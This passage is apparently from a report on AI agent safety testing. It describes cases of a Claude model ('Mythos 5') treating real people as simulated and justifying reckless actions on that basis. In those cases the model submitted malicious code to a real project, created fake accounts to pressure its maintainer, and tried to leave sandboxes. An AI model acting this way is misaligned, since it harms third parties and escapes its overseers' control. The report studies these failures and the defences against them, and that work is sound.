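Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the bias. One possible cause is that many training tasks are simulations, so a model that assumes a task is simulated whenever it is uncertain will usually be right during training. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that the task was simulated. It was right that those tasks were simulated, but it learned nothing about what to do when it might be wrong.

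Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5. The training for one included tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure on them. The company released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable, and now believes that leaving out those tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, while the released model scored 4.1.

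### The UK institute's replay

UK AISI had its own incident in July, but its staff had given the models internet access on purpose. It found that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs of a single exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Cyber Daily. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. That is roughly one run in five, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first search, though the exercises differed.

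In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. In August the institute was still unsure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

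Long-running agents make summaries of their earlier work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and removed words such as "persona", which wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. A program without internet access simulated everything that happened next.

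After about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model continued in only 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. A direct prohibition worked far better than facts about the target, but not well enough to rely on. The edited summary still listed the attack among its next steps, so the model was working from contradictory notes. It had also already started an attack, which may be why it was harder to stop than in Anthropic's replays.

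Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a project file containing instructions for Claude. Many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude as an assistant. In 34 percent, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. This argument assumes that the attack was the intended solution.

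The researchers identified 15 types of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas a careless judge would sometimes err in the other direction. The model also used more of these arguments as its attack went on. New evidence doesn't explain the increase, since another model rated the tool results as evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 replays, and as evidence for a link in only one.

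Telling Mythos 5 to investigate whether the maintainer was real didn't help. It concluded in every run that the person was simulated, while the other models the researchers tested usually concluded that the person was real. The experiment was a simulation, so it is unclear what a careful investigator should have concluded from what the models could see.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm real people; Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in only three, all from Anthropic.

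### New simulations, and a new problem

Replaying a transcript puts a model in the middle of an attack. To see whether models would start one themselves, both organisations built new exercises with simulated networks. The table gives the share of runs in which each of four Claude models misbehaved.

| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox, Anthropic's coding tasks | Attempt to deliver malicious code, AISI's exercise |
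|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

In the capture-the-flag exercise, the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did any of several things, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. AISI's last column requires a more advanced step, which partly explains its lower figures. The coding tasks could not be completed without testing or crossing the boundary of the sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Those tasks show that the behaviour isn't confined to cybersecurity.

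Mythos 5 did by far the worst in both security exercises, and the newer models improved on it. The exact rates are much less informative than this comparison. The AI model that ran Anthropic's exercise tried to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce. Nobody knows how often ordinary use creates the conditions that led to these actions, such as an impossible task with unclear permission.

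A more basic difficulty is that in every run in which a model did severe harm, its reasoning treated something about the situation as fake, and this time it was right. In 76 percent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 percent, it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people for bots or actors. If the auditor's messages revealed the simulation, the model had good reason to think so, and it might behave better on the real internet.

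Newer Claude models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did in AISI's exercise, and this suspicion may have lowered the rates. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment.

### A combination that nobody had tested

Anthropic acknowledges that it did not anticipate any of this in its tests before release. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and also had no intended solution within its scope. The drone's image monitor had a similar problem with a picture that combined ordinary values in an unusual way. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If an exercise has 20 features that can each be present or absent, they form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

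Anthropic has since added exercises of this type to its standard tests, along with checks that don't depend on predicting the next combination. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* sets out rules for Anthropic and its outside testers. Cyber tests run without internet access by default, and someone must verify the isolation before each evaluation. Testers should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirm that the exercise has a solution. During the run, a monitor given the permitted scope tracks the model's actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model exceeds it.

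The rules also say that testers' prompts should now include "You should not access the internet" in place of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network and makes the old statement false. But the replays suggest that an instruction given at the start of a run lasting many hours may influence the model much less by the time it finds an open connection. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic plans to work out with each tester whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its own cyber tests.

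## An office agent given tasks it was not tested on

Anthropic's testers knew which exercise Claude was working on, but a company that gives an AI agent to its office staff doesn't know what they will ask it to do. It can't test every task in advance, so it relies on safe behaviour carrying over from the tested tasks to new ones.

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent's safety carries over to new tasks. The researchers, at Tel Aviv University, trained student models to reproduce a teacher's actions, a method called imitation learning. Some students copied a teacher that performed its tasks and ignored safety. Others copied a teacher that performed the same tasks safely, by avoiding known dangers, coping with disturbances, or both. The researchers measured how far each student's actions were from its own teacher's,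 on training tasks and on new ones. They did not compare task scores, because safety requirements can lower the best achievable score.

### Copying a safe teacher

The first experiment used a simulated system whose next state is a linear function of its current state, the agent's action and a disturbance. Each task specifies how much weight to give each kind of deviation from the target. The unsafe teacher uses the best controller for random disturbances, and the safe teacher uses the best controller for the worst disturbances of a limited total size.

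In the second experiment, a simulated quadcopter flew to a target position. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes. Another had learned to fly while an adversary pushed the quadcopter with a force of up to a fifth of its weight. The students trained on 30 targets and were tested on 10 new ones.

The third experiment is the closest to office work. The student, the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, clicked and typed in a program for managing customer records. The teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without seven safety rules in its prompt. One rule requires a warning before the agent saves personal data, and another before it enters a phone number that doesn't have ten digits. The researchers used 24 task templates for training, such as creating an account with a given name, phone number and state, and kept six others as new tasks. The student never saw the rules and had to infer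 them from the teacher's actions.

| Experiment | Teacher | Error on seen tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Unsafe | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Linear control | Safe | 0.02% | 40% |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids cubes | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter | Safe, resists pushes | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |

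In the first five rows, the error is the squared distance between the student's action and the teacher's, relative to the squared size of the teacher's action. In the last two, it is the share of the student's actions that don't exactly match the teacher's.

Students copied the safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on tasks they had seen, but copied the safe ones much less accurately on new tasks. The gap remained when the linear-control students trained on the exact controllers for 64,000 tasks, so a shortage of examples for each task doesn't explain it. Their errors on new tasks were 12.7 percent with the safe teacher and 0.14 percent with the unsafe one.

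With customer records, the unsafe student was about 1 point worse on new tasks, while the safe student was more than 9 points worse. So a manager who saw such an agent do new tasks well would learn little about whether it still gave the right warnings.

However, the figures for customer records don't measure harm. Over 270 runs, the safe teacher took 2,673 actions and the unsafe teacher took 2,349. The extra 324 actions are about 12 percent of the safe teacher's total, and most are presumably warnings. The student could have lost those 9 points by getting most of the warnings wrong on new tasks. But a warning counts as wrong whether the student leaves it out or just words it differently, and only leaving it out is dangerous.

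The student was also far smaller than the models companies would normally use for office work, and a company would usually put its safety rules in the prompt. A larger model that could read the rules might do much better on new tasks. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only imitation learning, so other training methods, such as learning from trial and error, might give different results.

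### Why safe control can depend more sharply on the task

Slutzky and colleagues argue that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough, because a small change in the task can require a large change in the safe action. They measure this sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. If the constant is $L$, a student that reuses the controller from a training task at distance $\delta$ from the new task may be wrong by as much as $L\delta$.

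The simplest case has a single number $x$, the distance from the target:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t + w_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the agent's action, $w_t$ is the disturbance and $a$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the deviation that remains after one step. The cost of each step is $q x_t^2 + u_t^2$, so a task is just a value of $q$. Both teachers choose $u_t = -k x_t$ and differ only in how strongly they correct. For the safe teacher, the best value is

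$$k_{\text{safe}} = \min\left(a,\ \frac{q}{1-a}\right)$$

while the unsafe teacher's is roughly $aq/(1-a^2)$ when $q$ is small. Take $a = 0.1$ and raise $q$ from 0.02 to 0.07. The unsafe value rises from 0.0020 to 0.0066, and the safe value rises from 0.022 to 0.078, a change twelve times as large. The effect of a single random push shrinks by 90 percent in one step anyway, so the unsafe teacher has little to correct. The safe teacher prepares for a steady push in one direction, where correcting is worth much more and the right amount depends heavily on $q$.

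For systems with many variables, the researchers prove that

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,(2+4\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert)}\ \text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

The matrix $A$ corresponds to $a$, $B$ describes the effect of actions, and $R$ sets the penalty for them. The double bars denote a matrix's size. The factor $\alpha$ is at most 1 and is highest when the most persistent deviations are also the easiest to correct and correcting them incurs the smallest penalty.

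The fraction can be arbitrarily large, but only when $\lVert A\rVert$ is close to zero, meaning that deviations almost vanish by themselves in one step. In the example with $a = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees a ratio of 1.7, while the true ratio is 11. With $a = 0.2$, the guaranteed ratio falls below 1, so the theorem no longer establishes a gap, though the true ratio is 6. The proof also requires $\lVert A\rVert$ to be below a limit, about 0.26 here, and the matrices to have a special symmetric form. Simulations showed a ratio above 1 even when these conditions failed.

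The theorem shows that safety can be harder to carry over even for a student that has learned every training task perfectly. It doesn't show that office tasks have this structure. The evidence for office tasks is the experiment with six new templates.

### Checking an invoicing agent

Suppose a company has an agent that enters suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders and prepares payments. The agent has completed 300 test tasks in a sandbox without taking a harmful action, such as paying the wrong account. The company now wants to use it for real work and give it a live email account so it can ask suppliers about errors. The company can compare the sandbox with the real setting, feature by feature, to see whether the test result still applies.

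| Feature | In the 300 tests | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Invoices and payments | Invoices and payments (90%), correspondence with suppliers (10%) |
| Tools | Copy of the accounting system | Real accounting system and live email |
| Permissions | Change the copy | Change real records, email any address |
| Reversibility | Testers reset everything | Staff can cancel a payment until evening, but nobody can recall an email |
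| People affected | None | Suppliers, customers and staff |
| Length | Up to 20 steps | Up to 200 steps if a supplier replies |
| Oversight | A tester reads every log afterwards | A clerk checks payments above €5,000 |

Some of these differences make a mistake more harmful without making it more likely. For example, a wrong payment does damage only in the live system, not in the copy. Other differences, such as longer tasks, can make harmful actions more frequent. If every 20 steps carried an independent 1 percent risk of a harmful action, a 200-step task would carry a 9.6 percent risk of at least one.

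Email is the most important difference because it can also affect familiar tasks. If the company connects it for every task, an agent entering an ordinary invoice could send a customer's data to the wrong person. A fraudster could also email the agent instructions to change a bank account. A check on task type alone would accept 90 percent of the work, although nobody had tested any of it with email connected.

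The company can avoid this by having its software connect email only for correspondence. Suppose it does, and that the other 90 percent of tasks then match the tests in every way that affects the agent's behaviour. If the true rate of harmful actions on those tasks is $p$, the chance of 300 tests without one is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5 percent when $p$ is 0.99 percent, so the upper bound at 95 percent confidence is about 1 percent. For correspondence there is no evidence at all, so the worst case is that every such task ends in harm:

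$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 10.9\%$$

A competent agent would almost certainly do better than this bound, but the tests don't justify a tighter one. At 1,000 tasks a month, the bound allows 109 harmful tasks instead of 10.

Nearly all of the 10.9 percent comes from the untested share, so the company should measure that share carefully. If it found 20 correspondence tasks in a random sample of 200, the true share could still be about 14 percent, which would raise the bound to about 15 percent. Sampling the tests from records of real work, as OpenAI does with conversations, would give roughly the right mix of tasks.

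The 300 tests must also be independent. If they consist of ten variations on each of 30 templates, and the agent's safety depends mainly on the template, they count as only about 30 independent tests. The bound for new templates is then 9.5 percent, even before anyone adds email. The Tel Aviv benchmark has a similar structure, with 270 runs from 30 templates.

The next table shows how the company's choices affect the worst case, assuming that the 300 tests were independent and that any extra tests also produce no harmful actions.

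| What the company does | Upper bound on harmful tasks |
|---|---|
| Connects email for every task | 100% |
| Connects email only for correspondence | 10.9% |
| Also runs 33 more invoice tests | 10.8% |
| Runs 33 correspondence tests instead | 0.9% |
| Allows only drafts, and a clerk stops 90 percent of harmful ones | 1.9% |
| Withholds email and leaves correspondence to staff | 0.9% |

Adding 33 correspondence tests brings the bound back below 1 percent because the 333 tests then have the same mix as real use. Adding 33 more invoice tests would hardly help. The bound applies only to the average over all tasks. For correspondence alone, 33 clean tests leave a bound of 8.7 percent, or about one task in 12. The company can't recall an email once it is sent, so it may want 300 correspondence tests as well.

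Withholding email is the easiest option to justify, because software can enforce it exactly and the company needs no further evidence about how the agent would use email. But staff must then do a tenth of the work themselves. Letting the agent write drafts is a compromise that depends on the clerk's review. The 90 percent figure is assumed, so the company would have to measure it, and a clerk who approves dozens of good drafts a day may stop reading them closely.

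### Splitting the check into layers

The invoicing company made this comparison once, by hand, but agents' tools and tasks change often. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose building such checks into the software around the agent. Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract, meaning that if a stated assumption holds, the layer provides a stated guarantee with a certain probability. That guarantee then serves as the assumption for the next layer.

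- The user layer compares the agent's plan with the request and with company policy, before the agent observes anything.
- The operational layer checks whether the current situation lies within the operational design domain. If it does, this layer sets the agent's degree of autonomy, its permitted tools and how long it may work before the next checkpoint.
- The functional layer checks actions while the agent carries them out.

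For the invoicing agent, the user layer could reject a plan to pay an unapproved supplier. The operational layer could detect that email is live and allow only drafts. The functional layer could check the account number on each payment.

If the three guarantees hold with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, the chance that all of them hold is at least

$$p_U + p_O + p_F - 2$$

Three layers at 99 percent therefore give at least 97 percent, and a 99 percent guarantee for the whole system requires about 99.7 percent from each. This bound holds even if the layers tend to fail together.

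Bensalem and colleagues also give a bound that is meant to be tighter, which adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. That bound is wrong. Suppose all three layers rely on the same language model and always fail together, in 10 percent of cases. Each layer then works with probability 0.9, and each of the three pairs fails together with probability 0.1. The formula gives $2.7 - 2 + 0.3 = 1$, or perfect safety, but the true figure is 90 percent. A company that used this bound would be falsely reassured when its layers were least independent.

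Bensalem and colleagues argue that three layers are necessary because the information to be checked becomes available at different times. Policy is known before the agent observes the world, the state of the world is known before it acts, and some effects become visible only as it acts. A single program could run all three checks at the right moments, but Bensalem and colleagues reply that it would contain the same three stages inside one component. This defends the claim, but it also means that the claim is mainly about when checks must happen and gives little indication of how well they will work.

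Estimating the probabilities is a more practical problem, because each step of an agent's work depends on the earlier ones and standard formulas for independent data don't apply. The researchers also acknowledge that three successive checks take time, and that an overcautious layer could block all useful work.

They would like the guarantees to weaken gradually as a situation moves away from the tested conditions, which requires a way to measure that distance. For a drone's altitude, the distance is a number of metres, but there is no accepted way to measure how far writing to a supplier is from matching an invoice. The operational layer could also miss a live email account if nobody had listed email among its conditions.

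### Choosing tests that represent the work

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Benchmark Islands* that existing benchmarks have a different mix of tasks from real use and often leave out rare but serious situations. They propose grouping the possible situations by features such as task type, tools, length and severity of consequences. Testers would estimate how common each group is and how much harm a failure would do, then use both estimates to choose and weight the tests.

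The researchers demonstrated parts of this approach on 13 systems, using 100 synthetic scenarios and five simulated tools. As in the Tel Aviv study, competence was a poor guide to safety. Every system succeeded in at least 88 percent of the scenarios that tested ordinary reliability, but the median system behaved acceptably in only five of the 22 safety scenarios, which included plausible requests to disclose confidential data.

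They then made two changes to every system. They marked everything that came back from a tool as untrusted data, and they added a confirmation gate that blocked risky actions, such as sending a message. The median failure score, weighted by severity, fell from 0.41 to 0.10, though Qwen3-32B's fell only from 0.46 to 0.44. The researchers count an attempted forbidden action as a failure even if the gate stops it, so a model with a poor score might still do little harm behind a working gate. Because they made both changes together, the results don't show how much the gate contributed.

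These scores don't estimate how often the systems would cause harm in an office, because the researchers wrote many of the scenarios to be difficult. Weighting the scenarios by frequency would estimate the average failure rate, although the frequencies for a new product are guesses. Giving extra weight to severe cases means the score no longer estimates that rate and depends on someone's judgement of severity.

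Qi and colleagues note another limit that matters for the invoicing company. The changes worked on models that the researchers had not used to design them, but every scenario used the same sandbox and tools. The results therefore provide no evidence that the changes would work as well in a different kind of job.

### Stating the context in a safety case

A safety case can combine such tests with other evidence. For the invoicing agent, its context would include the model version, the tools and permissions, the types of task and the person who reviews payments. Connecting the agent to email would change that context, so the company would have to revise the safety case before relying on it again.

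Stating the context doesn't ensure that anyone checks it, so the company could pair each condition with a test and a response if the test fails. For example, if the case assumes that the agent has no email access, a program could check the agent's permissions before every task and block the task if it finds an email account.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) supports safety cases but criticises how AI developers have adopted them. Many proposed cases argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where testing is only one part of an argument that also covers design decisions from the start of development. The 300 clean tests supply only the testing part. Building the payment system so that the agent can never add a bank account would be stronger evidence on that risk, because the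 restriction would also hold for tasks nobody had tested.

Others doubt that safety cases are useful at all. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that the approach worsens people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may well look less hard for reasons to think it isn't. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", where the document merely approves a decision that someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development and use. That answers the objection only if the company is willing to let unfavourable evidence stop a release.

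### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

The EU AI Act makes part of this checking a legal duty, only for systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, determines the intended purpose, including the specific context and conditions of use. Under Article 26, the deployer, an organisation that uses the system, must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows the provider's instructions for use. It must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

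The instructions therefore set out in writing the range the deployer has to stay inside. If the instructions for a high-risk agent ruled out live email, the deployer would breach Article 26 by connecting an email account. If they didn't mention email, the deployer would face the same ambiguity that Waymo and California faced over closed lanes.

Deployers must also monitor the system and, if a risk emerges, inform those concerned and suspend use (Steptoe, *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems*, 2024). Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace (European Commission, *Article 26*).

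None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard on high-risk systems had appeared, covering quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

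The invoicing agent would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 26 would not require its owner to check anything. That would change if the company started using the agent to rank job applicants. As Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a deployer that repurposes a system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations. These include writing the instructions for use.
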